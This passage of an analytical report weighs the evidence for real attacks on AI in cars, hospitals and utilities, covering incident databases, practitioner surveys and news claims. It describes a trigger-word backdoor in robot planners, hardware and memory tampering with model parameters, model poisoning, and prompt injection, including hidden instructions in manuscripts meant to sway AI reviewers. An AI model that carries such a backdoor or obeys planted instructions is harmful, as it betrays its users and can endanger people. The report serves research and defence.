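Dragos concludes that the models contributed speed and a basic knowledge of industrial systems that the intruder seems to have lacked. The models found the gateway within hours and cut work on the attack tools from days or weeks to hours, but the techniques were well known. Dragos, which sells software that monitors industrial networks, argues that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without such monitoring. In Monterrey, however, the intruder did not get past the login. The company's finding that AI added no new industrial capability is more persuasive, because a seller of monitoring software has little incentive to play down the danger.

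Six months later, in August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated programs against Siemens controllers in American factories, power systems, waterworks and other sites. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors according to rules an engineer has written. It does not normally contain an AI model that an attacker could deceive.

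The agencies rightly call this "an active threat", though it is at an early stage. They describe attackers who search for poorly protected controllers, disguise their programs as monitoring tools, and read and write data on the devices. They think the purpose is probably to develop the attacks and prepare for later disruption. The notice lists damage that could follow, such as safety incidents and broken equipment, but reports none. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing.

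OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a machine-written entry, goes further, claiming that the campaign "has already resulted in harm or disruption". It also classifies the campaign as an AI incident. That may be correct under the OECD's definition, but it would be wrong to count such entries as attacks on AI.

### Why few intruders need to deceive a model

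An intruder who wants money or disruption can usually get it more easily without deceiving AI. The access needed to falsify a model's input, as in the experiments on scans and sensor readings, is often enough to lock files, erase computers or operate pumps.

The effort after the break-in also differs. A gang can use the same ransomware on a hospital, a school and a brewery. An attack on a model has to suit that model and its data, and its success depends on several things going right. Let p₁ be the chance that the model gives the wrong output, p₂ the chance that staff or machinery act on it, and p₃ the chance that no other safeguard steps in. Then:

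chance of the intended effect = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

In an invented example, an attack fools the model 90% of the time, staff act on the wrong output half the time, and other safeguards miss the error one time in five. The attack then has its intended effect in 9% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2). If ransomware stops the same organisation in half of attempts, deceiving the model is worthwhile only if each success brings in more than five times as much as a ransomware success, even when both attacks cost the same. A high success rate against a model, like many achieved in the laboratory, may therefore not interest a criminal.

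Extortion also requires the victim to know about the attack, so a hospital that doesn't know it has received false scans will not pay anyone. A criminal could announce that some scans were false and demand money to identify them, but would have to prove it. Locking the whole archive puts the same pressure on the hospital with less work.

Ginter and colleagues think that states, despite having more money and patience than gangs, also choose the cheapest tools that will do the job. An advanced tool loses value once used, because defenders study it and adapt, so it makes sense to save it. The attack on the Norwegian dam fits this view, as does an article quoted in Government Technology's *No Longer Invisible*, which says that attackers on infrastructure frequently rely on default passwords and outdated settings instead of advanced malware. In April 2026, US agencies warned that a group affiliated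 with Iran was exploiting controllers in American water, energy and local government systems.

By the same argument, if attackers hold their best methods back, the absence of attacks on AI shows that they have not needed such attacks, but it is weak evidence about whether they could carry them out. Ginter and colleagues draw this conclusion about states' capabilities in general. The easy routes may not stay open. If a utility disconnects its controllers from the internet and replaces default passwords, ordinary sabotage becomes harder, and its AI may become a more attractive target. For now, AI's growing skill at hacking mostly reduces the incentive to attack AI systems, because it makes the ordinary routes even easier.

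### When a false output is worth more than an outage

Some attackers, most clearly those who want to hurt a particular patient, would gain more from a wrong answer that nobody noticed than from an outage. Mitra and colleagues consider d-Nav, an approved system that uses machine learning to recommend insulin doses. Patients use it at home, with no clinician to question the dose. If it stopped working, the patient would notice and could ask a doctor. But if it received false glucose readings, it might recommend too much insulin, and the dangerous fall in blood sugar could look like an ordinary complication of diabetes.

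Mitra and colleagues had a language model describe how such an attack might proceed, but nobody carried it out. Their tool does not account for the system's existing safeguards, and the attacker would need a weakness in the patient's home network. Still, the economic argument does not hold in this example, because the attacker would have no use for a ransom or a shutdown.

Slow sabotage is another case. Attackers who reveal themselves, as those in Poland did when they erased the control devices, lose their access within days. If the attackers in Poland had made a maintenance model report worn turbines as healthy, they might have done damage for months and kept their access. But they would have had to understand the turbines, the model and the maintenance schedule, which erasing a device does not require. Financial fraud could work similarly. A trader who knew that a utility's demand forecast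 was false might profit for as long as the utility trusted it.

False data has already misled people in charge of heavy machinery, though no one has reported that AI was involved. Ginter and colleagues describe two ships that ran aground after interference with satellite positioning, the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea and the *Meghna Princess* near the Russian port of Ust-Luga. They attribute the *Antonia*'s grounding to jamming in one passage and in another to spoofing, which a crew is less likely to notice. If it was spoofing, attackers in conflict zones have caused physical damage by spoofing sensors. A ship steered by AI that relied on the same signal would have been just as exposed.

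In a third case, a 15-year-old reportedly broke into an Italian system that sets routes for ships in the Mediterranean and changed the courses of several, including oil tankers. The system appeared to work normally while giving crews wrong instructions, much as a corrupted model would mislead a plant operator. Ginter and colleagues recommend independently checking any outside data that physical operations depend on. This helps only if the attacker cannot falsify both the data and the source used to check it.

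An attack of this kind is also less likely to be recorded. Like an altered scan, a slightly corrupted forecast might raise no suspicion, and Ginter and colleagues count an attack only if it becomes public and they are confident that it was deliberate. Large effects are harder to hide because they give people a reason to investigate. Investigators found Stuxnet, for example, even though it produced false readings.

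## What incident databases and practitioner surveys can show

News reports and investigations can establish that a particular attack happened, but not how common such attacks are. To estimate that, people use databases of AI incidents and surveys of those who build AI systems. Both are easy to misread. Each database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and most don't require an attacker.

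### What gets into the collections

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 submissions by the middle of 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors had come across an article and passed it on. Human editors had grouped the submissions into 1,460 incidents. An event qualifies if it involves an alleged harm or near harm and an AI system is implicated. Because the database relies on news coverage, it will almost certainly include a robotaxi crash in San Francisco but probably not a bad forecast at a small-town waterworks.

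The database has a field for the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that such fields are optional and editors fill them in inconsistently. A search for deliberate attacks therefore finds only the cases labelled as such and may miss others.

The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is automated. Its software takes groups of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries describe something that had not yet caused harm. The software processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after the first reports may create a second entry for the same event.

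This inflates the totals a great deal. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to establish a trend.

Even an accurate count of incidents can't show whether a system is becoming safer unless we also know how much it is used. Mengesha and colleagues used other data to estimate that harmful conversations of this kind had increased by a factor of about 1.7 between the two years, while all conversations about self-harm had tripled. A smaller share of those conversations was therefore harmful, even though the total number of harmful ones grew. Attacks on robotaxis could likewise double in a year because there were twice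 as many robotaxis.

### Incidents and exercises in MITRE ATLAS

The third collection, *ATLAS*, covers only deliberate attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, created it in October 2020 to catalogue techniques for attacking AI and illustrate them with case studies. (It is unrelated to the lidar benchmark of the same name.) Security companies often cite the case studies as a record of real attacks. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, calls them "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals".

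Many readers would not count some of these cases as real. In the guide's opening example, a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's red team, employees whose job is to attack the company's systems, fooled one of its internal models. Another case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, is further from an attack. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a model that resembled the company's malware detector, then found inputs that evaded that model. The entry is labelled "Exercise", but people who see only the total number of cases won't know that.

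The number of case studies in MITRE ATLAS roughly doubled, from 33 in September 2025 (MITRE's *Updates*, 2025) to 57 in May 2026 (CyberDefenders) and 68 a few months later (EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*). The increase coincided with a project with 16 companies to collect more cases. The project made it easier to submit cases, moved the catalogue to monthly releases and added more than 20 case studies (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Attacks may also have become more frequent, but the total can't show whether they did.

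The total also doesn't show how many cases concern cars, medicine or infrastructure. CyberDefenders illustrates the range with examples involving malware detectors, a cloud service and chatbots. The 16 companies include a hospital operator and a maker of industrial controllers but no carmaker, so any shortage of cases about cars could partly reflect who contributes.

The catalogue now has a better tool for separating laboratory work from crime. In September 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by maturity, and in 2026 it added a filter that lets users sort by the grade:

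| MITRE's grade | What it requires | Nearest stage of realisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in research | 1 |
| Demonstrated | It worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system | 2 |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident against a system with AI | 3 |

There is no further grade for physical harm or recurrence. Each grade also applies to a technique across all sectors. If thieves deceive a face check at a bank, evasion counts as realised, even if nobody has ever tried it on a road sign. A hospital or carmaker that filters for realised techniques will therefore see those that attackers have used in any sector, which may be a poor guide to what they will do to a scanner or a car.

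### Eight supposedly real cases

In 2023 three researchers examined how real such cases were. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, took most of their cases from ATLAS and added some well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. They defined a real-world attack as one that somebody carried out maliciously, outside academia, against an organisation that did not want it. They then looked for six kinds of problem:

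- the attacker had an easier way to get the same result;
- the attack would not achieve a plausible attacker's goal;
- ordinary security measures would largely prevent it;
- it took place in a purely academic setting;
- academics carried it out realistically, but without malice;
- outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the victim, with no confirmed use by criminals.

| Case | What happened | Problems |
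|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers disguised malware with text taken from the product's list of safe programs | Reported to the victim |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by sending it many sentences | Academic, no malice, weak motive |
| Face recognition company | A badly configured server exposed training data and code | Reported to the victim |
| Patch on a hat | A printed pattern stopped a system from recognising the wearer | Academic, weak motive, easier ways exist |
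| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to evade the original | Weak motive, reported to the victim |
| Chinese tax office | Thieves passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes | Ordinary measures would have helped |
| Bing search | Google produced evidence that Microsoft was copying its search results | None |
| Voice check | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong speaker | Academic, ordinary defence, weak motive |

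Only the tax office case, in which thieves used false invoices to obtain $77 million, is clearly a crime against a working AI system. The Bing case has no listed problem, but Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed machine learning for it. None of the eight cases involves a car, a hospital or a utility.

One success in eight cases can't be treated as a success rate, because the cases weren't chosen at random. The six problems also measure different things. The third shows that the tax office could have protected itself cheaply, for example by issuing cryptographic keys in person, but the theft still happened. Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the 2016 campaign in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. That rule would also exclude putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi, the kind of attack on AI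 in cars with the best evidence.

Raff and colleagues argued that medical cases were lacking because ransomware has advantages for attackers over deceiving a model, though they expected this to change as ordinary security improves. Attacks on hospitals since then have supported their explanation.

Later counts still mix real attacks with research. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) assembled 93 threats to machine learning. They took 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic literature. They describe the ATLAS entries as real-world incidents. The list is useful for planning defences, but 59% of it comes from papers. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset with ATLAS in its name. ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, so most of the 500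 cannot be documented ATLAS cases.

### What practitioners have reported

Surveys can uncover attacks that never made the news, though early ones found few. Around 2022, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Some reported poisoning or evasion of systems in use, but the number of incidents was low. In a 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that people who evade AI for a living use simple tricks and have little need for the mathematics in academic papers.

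Grosse and a partly different team then asked why it was low. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners on what outsiders could see and change in their AI systems. About 9% worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, and 15% worked in health care. The survey ran from April to July 2023, so it predates most of today's language-model products.

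Researchers had often assumed that attackers would have more access than they would actually get. A white-box evasion attack needs both the model and a way to send it inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. A black-box attack doesn't need the model, and 34.6% of respondents were open to one in principle. But 8 of the 11 black-box methods that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only about 29% of respondents allowed outsiders that many. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, researchers had altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.

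These figures help to explain why incidents are scarce, but they are somewhat less reassuring now. Anthropic's finding that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor suggests that a poisoner may need far less than 10% of the data. Also, 48.1% of respondents built on models from other organisations, so an attacker could get in through those models without tampering with the respondents' own data.

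The survey answers are harder to apply to cars. An engineer at a car company could truthfully say that outsiders cannot query the model, even though anyone can give it an input by putting a sticker in view of the car's camera. Grosse and colleagues left differences between industries to later work, and 9% of 271 is only about 25 people.

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. They concluded that the question had not yielded enough information and dropped it from the analysis. This is a pity, because nobody can interpret a lack of reported attacks without some idea of how many attacks people would notice.

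### What a count of zero means

Suppose that observers follow n robotaxi rides and record no attack with stickers, projections or lasers. If each ride independently has a chance r of such an attack, the chance of recording none is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The larger r is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

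95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

This assumes that observers notice every attack. If they notice only a share d, the chance that a ride contains an attack that somebody notices is rd, and the bound becomes

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/(nd)

Here is the calculation for 10 million rides. The number of rides and the values of d are illustrations.

| Share of attacks noticed (d) | Highest rate consistent with none recorded | Attacks this would mean in 10 million rides |
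|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.3 million rides | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 333,000 rides | 30 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 3,333 rides | 3,000 |

At the 21 million rides a year that Waymo's figures imply, the first row would allow about 6 attacks a year and the second about 63. The last column equals 3/d regardless of the number of rides. More rides therefore lower the highest possible rate, but the number of attacks that could have gone unnoticed in the record depends only on how good people are at noticing them. If d is zero, there is no upper limit.

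The bound is an upper limit on the attack rate, not an estimate of it. Ten uneventful rides are consistent with an attack rate as high as 26%, but that figure is high because there is so little data, and it gives no reason to fear the eleventh ride. The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same and that attacks are independent. Attackers may all start in the same month, after somebody publishes a cheap method, and a clean record from the previous year would have given no warning. The rides counted in n also have to be relevant to the attack in question. Ten million rides in dry, sunny cities provide little evidence about a laser attack that works best at night, and none about attacks on hospitals.

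Rates this low still matter to anyone who has to decide on a defence. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model, which is right with probability A but which every attack fools, with a hardened model that treats attacks like any other input but is less accurate by z. If every error costs the same and hardening is free, the hardened model makes fewer errors overall when

z < A × p

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With A at 95% and p at 1%, hardening is worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in a million is an attack, it may add no more than about one error per million inputs. The answer changes if an attacker's errors are much worse than ordinary ones. If each costs a thousand times as much, hardening may add nearly one error per thousand inputs before it stops being worthwhile. A company that doesn't know whether p is one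 in a million or thirty in a million is therefore missing something it needs.

Raising d can tighten the bound without more data. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies pick predictions at random and check them thoroughly, to put an upper bound on the share that attackers could have changed. If a hospital checked 3,000 randomly chosen scans by a method that would reveal any tampering, and found none, the bound would be 1 in 1,000. That is stronger evidence than a million unchecked scans with no reported tampering. Radiologists rereading the scans would miss the kind of tampering that deceived them in the experiments on CT images, but comparing the scans with the originals stored on the scanner would catch it.

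### Why an attack may leave no record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to appear in a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass it on to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If 70% of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, about 12% would pass all six (0.7⁶). A deliberate attack must pass a seventh, because somebody must also realise that the failure was not an accident, which would reduce the share to about 8%. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows that d could be 0.1 without negligence or a cover-up at any one step.

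The seventh filter removes some attacks much more often than others. A traffic cone on a robotaxi is plainly not a software fault, but the effects of a projected pedestrian or a falsified scan are much easier to mistake for an ordinary error. The public record will therefore contain more crude attacks than subtle ones, whatever attackers actually do. The many reports of blocked robotaxis are poor evidence that attackers prefer blocking, and the lack of reports of falsified scans is no better evidence that nobody falsifies them.

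Failed attempts are even less visible. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not announce themselves and victims rarely report failed attacks. They tried to determine whether AI-related cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure, but had to classify both trends as unknown.

Companies may also know of a weakness and keep quiet, or give outsiders no way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting security flaws at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Seven refused reports about AI outright, including the travel site Tripadvisor, which ruled attacks on its AI systems "ineligible". The researchers who tested Tesla's cars found that the company took a similar position on altered road scenes.

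The same study compared the companies' policies with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of them. Model theft and adversarial examples, which some of the largest companies and many academics concentrate on, made up less than 10% of the entries. False information and toxic content were far more common. Piao and colleagues suggest a possible mismatch between research and real harm. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect what gets reported, because users can see and share a racist answer but may never notice a successful adversarial example. The companies also came from a market-research firm's lists of AI products, so the comparison is weak evidence about carmakers or utilities.

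### What the reporting rules ask for

Compulsory reporting would avoid some of these gaps because it does not depend on a journalist's interest. Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings among the most reliable sources of data on harm. In the United States, NHTSA has since 2021 required companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving. But if a robotaxi stops suddenly for a false obstacle and nothing hits it, the company has no crash to report. Most of the attacks shown in experiments would cause this kind of incident. If an attack does cause a crash, the records will probably list the cause as unexplained unless the company investigates and discloses what it finds.

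The FDA's reports on faulty medical devices have a similar weakness, because they depend largely on harm having occurred and use categories that can hide an attack.

A 2022 US law requires operators of utilities and other critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours, but the requirement takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and had not completed it by the end of 2025. The proposal covers serious losses of system integrity as well as outages, so a corrupted model could qualify. But the 72 hours begin only when the operator reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so an operator who mistakes a corrupted forecast for an ordinary bad one would not have to report it.

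Incident-reporting laws written specifically for AI cover few of the systems in cars, hospitals and utilities. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the European Union, California and New York had such laws, and New York's reporting duty begins in 2027. The two American laws apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The EU's AI Act is broader and requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. A regulator in one country could therefore know about an attack on a hospital's software without hospitals that use the same software in another country finding out.

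## Warnings and headlines compared with their sources

Most people learn about attacks on AI from news stories, essays and security companies' announcements rather than from incident databases or conference papers. These accounts often omit which system the attacker targeted and what access they started with. For most of the claims below, the evidence supports a lower stage of realisation than the wording suggests. Some people who dismissed such claims were also wrong.

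### Stickers, robots and trigger words

The best-known claim is that a few stickers can fool a self-driving car. The stickers in the 2018 stop-sign study, which people often cite as proof, fooled research models that were not driving anything. The 2019 test in which a Tesla followed stickers into the oncoming lane is better evidence, but it supports stage two only for one driver-assistance system with a person at the wheel. There still seems to be no such road test of a car that drives itself.

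Researchers usually give a success rate for the model alone, so it is easy to misreport component-level success as system-level success. Two news stories about robots from autumn 2026 contain a similar mistake. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, wrote that malicious actors can take control of robots by injecting "trigger words" into AI models. gHale (2026), in *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words*, opened by naming ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both stories cover work at Binghamton University in New York State, which *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers tested none of those three products.

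The attack is a backdoor in a robot's planner. The robot sends a language model a task, such as "make coffee", and receives a list of steps. Many robots can share one model on a central server, so each adds a soft prompt, a short list of numbers that steers the model towards that robot's kind of work. Engineers find these numbers by training and leave the model itself unchanged. Let P be the soft prompt, x the task, F the model and y the correct plan. The attacker also chooses a trigger word τ and a harmful plan y*, and trains the soft prompt to

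minimise, over P, E[ L(F(P, x), y) ] + E[ L(F(P, x, τ), y*) ]

where L is the loss, as before. The first term keeps the plans normal when there is no trigger, and the second makes the model produce the harmful plan when there is one.

Al Nahian and colleagues used 5,000 examples of household tasks and poisoned about a tenth of the training data. They tested seven open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote all the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time when the request contained a trigger, and wrote safe plans at least 99.4% of the time when it didn't.

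An attacker might want many triggers, so as not to keep repeating one suspicious word. But a model trained on many arbitrary triggers tends to treat any odd word as a trigger. The team therefore had a program search for words that the model could tell apart from ordinary ones:

| Triggers | Success rate of the least reliable trigger | Harmful plans set off by other words |
|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen by hand | 86.7% | 71.6% |
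| 10, chosen by the program | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 20, chosen by hand | 84.7% | 40.3% |
| 20, chosen by the program | 98.1% | 1.6% |

All these figures describe written plans. The team also ran plans for six simple tasks in a household simulator, with no trigger in the request. Average success rates were slightly higher with the backdoor than without it, so an owner who looked only at the average would not suspect anything. Success on individual tasks changed more: with Llama 2, it fell from 91% to 70% for reading a book and rose from 5% to 51% for watching television. Averages for the five models tested ranged from 37% to 71%, with or without the backdoor, so none of these planners was close to being a usable product.

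The team also ran the attack on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger, the robot followed a plan that ended in cutting the hand. The attack succeeded at the system level, but in a single laboratory demonstration with no reported success rate.

The attacker needs to supply the training data or get into the place where the soft prompt is trained. Somebody must then say or type the trigger to the robot. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told reporters that the attacker does not need access to the large language model. That is true of the central model, but the attacker must still corrupt the soft prompt. Van Wonderen's statement that the team "hacked an LLM" could suggest a break-in, but the researchers built the compromised planner themselves. The attack is at stage one and targets a kitchen robot, not a car or anything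 in a hospital or utility.

Rakin's warning is still reasonable, because many robotics companies use models that somebody else has trained. The same group's defence, *PROTEA* (2026), has a second language model judge each step before the robot takes it. The system ignores irrelevant objects and keeps a record of how the others change. If the robot has put someone's medicine in a cardboard box, the second model can use the record to identify throwing the box away as harmful. Shiqi Zhang, another of the researchers, called the defence "reasonably accurate", according to gHale.

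### Hacked hardware

In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN that the hardware underlying "major AI models" was open to attack. The research came from Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for hardware and the basic software that controls it. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company partnered with the chipmaker Nvidia on the demonstration.

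Eclypsium altered the parameters of a running model. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

A company can verify that a model's file is genuine before loading it, but the computer then works from a copy in memory, and the attack changes that copy. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that the change must come from a "sufficiently privileged component". Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) reports that the easiest such component to attack is the host machine, the computer that runs the model.

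The headline omits this condition. As with the altered CT scans, the attack's main advantage is that it is harder to notice than cruder sabotage. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on access to memory block them. Those controls may protect a well-configured server, but a hospital server without them would still be vulnerable.

The demonstration used commercial hardware, so it supports stage two. The manufacturer cooperated in the exercise, and no real patient received the chest-pain advice.

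### Open registries and a comparison with Sandworm

The security company Trend Micro announced a case study it had contributed to MITRE ATLAS, describing it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" on a model in the cloud. The company also says the study shows how an attacker "could poison" a model. The announcement names no attacker, victim or date, and nothing in it indicates that anyone except researchers carried out the attack.

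Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries, which are online stores of packaged software, that outsiders could reach over the internet. About 70% of them, or some 5,600, let outsiders upload files, which could include altered models. But the company found only 1,453 models, so most of the registries can't have contained one. The count of open registries is useful to their owners, who can restrict access, but it does not show how many intruders have tried to exploit them.

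In the July 2026 Small Wars Journal essay *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, Scott Pleasants, a captain in the US Army Reserve, warns about attacks on AI by comparing them to an attack on Ukraine's power grid. In October 2022, the Russian military hacking unit Sandworm cut power during a missile attack by using the grid's own management software to trip circuit breakers. Pleasants says that this way of working "is coming for AI", and that every element of it carries over.

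The essay reports no Sandworm attack on an AI system, and its account of the blackout doesn't mention AI. Its evidence about AI is mostly academic research, such as a 2017 paper on backdoors. It calls Chinese military work on such attacks "plausibly underway", an inference from the close links between civilian and military research in China. The essay therefore supports stage one for AI.

Pleasants's comparison of model poisoning to the Ukrainian attack also conflicts with his own account of October 2022, in which Sandworm tripped the breakers directly. He bases the comparison on the claim that Sandworm corrupted the information operators relied on instead of tampering with the grid in real time. The blackout does show that a state will spend months studying a utility before it strikes, and an attack on a utility's AI might also require months of study.

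### Attacks using AI, and surveys of concern

Warnings often list attacks on AI together with attacks that use AI. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) warns that "self-driving cars could be subtly modified" and that deepfake videos could spread misinformation. Deepfakes are already common, but that does not make an attack on a car more likely. The remark about cars leaves out who would modify what, so readers cannot trace it to an experiment.

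Attacks that use AI sometimes also involve attacks on AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left online. The hackers used commercial models to develop attacks, and easily got around the restrictions meant to stop this. Getting around those restrictions is a real attack on AI by people with criminal aims, but the models were coding assistants, so the logs are poor evidence about software that reads scans or road signs.

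*How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats*, an article by Villadiego on the World Economic Forum's website, combines this confusion with another. It says that 87% of organisations identify AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. It does not name the survey, but the figure probably comes from the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which the page recommends to readers. Villadiego attributes the concern to attackers' use of AI in one in six successful data breaches, but that figure counts attacks made with AI, not vulnerabilities in AI systems.

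Even a perfectly worded survey of this kind would measure opinion. If 87% of organisations are worried, the share that has suffered an attack could be 50% or zero. A "fastest-growing" problem can also be rare, since going from one case to three is faster growth than going from 1,000 to 2,000. Grosse and colleagues' survey is more useful here because they asked about access instead of worry.

Villadiego's one detailed example from a utility is the 2023 attack by Iranian state-backed hackers on controllers at American waterworks, which forced operators to switch to manual control. The hackers exploited devices connected to the internet, and the article doesn't mention any AI in them. Villadiego, whose company Lumu Technologies sells network security, concludes that utilities need AI-driven network monitoring. His commercial interest doesn't make that advice wrong, but neither the survey figure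 nor the waterworks case is evidence that anyone is attacking utilities' AI.

### Dismissals that went too far

The title of a 2017 paper by Jiajun Lu and colleagues said there was "NO Need to Worry" about adversarial examples in self-driving cars. They had found that altered stop signs fooled a detector only from some distances and angles, and argued that a moving car would therefore soon read the sign correctly. Within weeks, other researchers had designed patterns that worked across a range of distances and angles. Lu and colleagues' conclusion held up better than their argument. In a 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues, the car kept stopping at altered signs until the researchers improved the attack.

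The road tests in which printed patches failed in 28 of 30 combinations covered only attacks that hide signs, so they do not show that sign attacks in general fail on production cars. In tests a year later, false signs appeared on two production cars' displays in nearly every run.

Eclypsium's demonstration is also relevant despite requiring privileged access, because attackers have ways to gain that access. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that uses electrical interference to flip bits in an Nvidia graphics chip's memory without accessing those bits directly. One flipped bit can greatly change a stored number if it is in the exponent, the part that sets the number's size. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, and a parameter that large can outweigh the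 rest of the calculation.

In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* reported that a newer attack had defeated error-correcting memory, a defence that repairs stray bit flips, on the same type of graphics card and gained full control of the host computer. An attacker who can run programs on such a card may therefore be able to get the access that Eclypsium assumed. Researchers demonstrated this attack too, on a workstation card, so it remains at stage two.

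Poisoning, which the NIST taxonomy considers difficult, has also become easier in some settings. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own machine, and made a lasting change to a model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, in which a web page makes a browser contact programs that outsiders should not be able to reach. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can poison a model without breaking into the company that built it.

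Prompt injection has moved furthest through the stages. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so this was stage two. A few weeks later the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 academic manuscripts telling AI reviewers to praise the work. Someone had planted the instructions to influence real reviews, so this was stage three, reached within a few years of the first demonstrations. Hospitals also use language models to read documents from outside, so the manuscripts are more relevant to them than another stop-sign experiment would be, but they don't show that anyone has planted instructions in a referral letter.

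### The case for early warning

Safety engineers generally try to find out how a machine could fail before it does. Carmakers, for example, crash-test a new model before anyone has died in it. By their standards, a stage-one attack is already worth investigating, without waiting for stage four, when somebody is hurt.

Harm may also follow soon after the first warning signs. Small Wars Journal points out that Sandworm was an unknown group doing early reconnaissance in 2014 and caused a power cut in 2015. A utility that began to redesign its controls after the reconnaissance would probably not have finished before the power cut.

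The strongest reason to act early is that cars and industrial devices last a long time. Villadiego notes that much industrial equipment still runs on Windows 95, NT or XP, and that utilities often can't install modern defences on it. Nvidia could fix NemoClaw with a software update, but a hospital can't easily add digital signatures to a scanner that wasn't designed for them. A car sold in 2026 may still be on the road in 2041, with the same cameras and perhaps the same computer.

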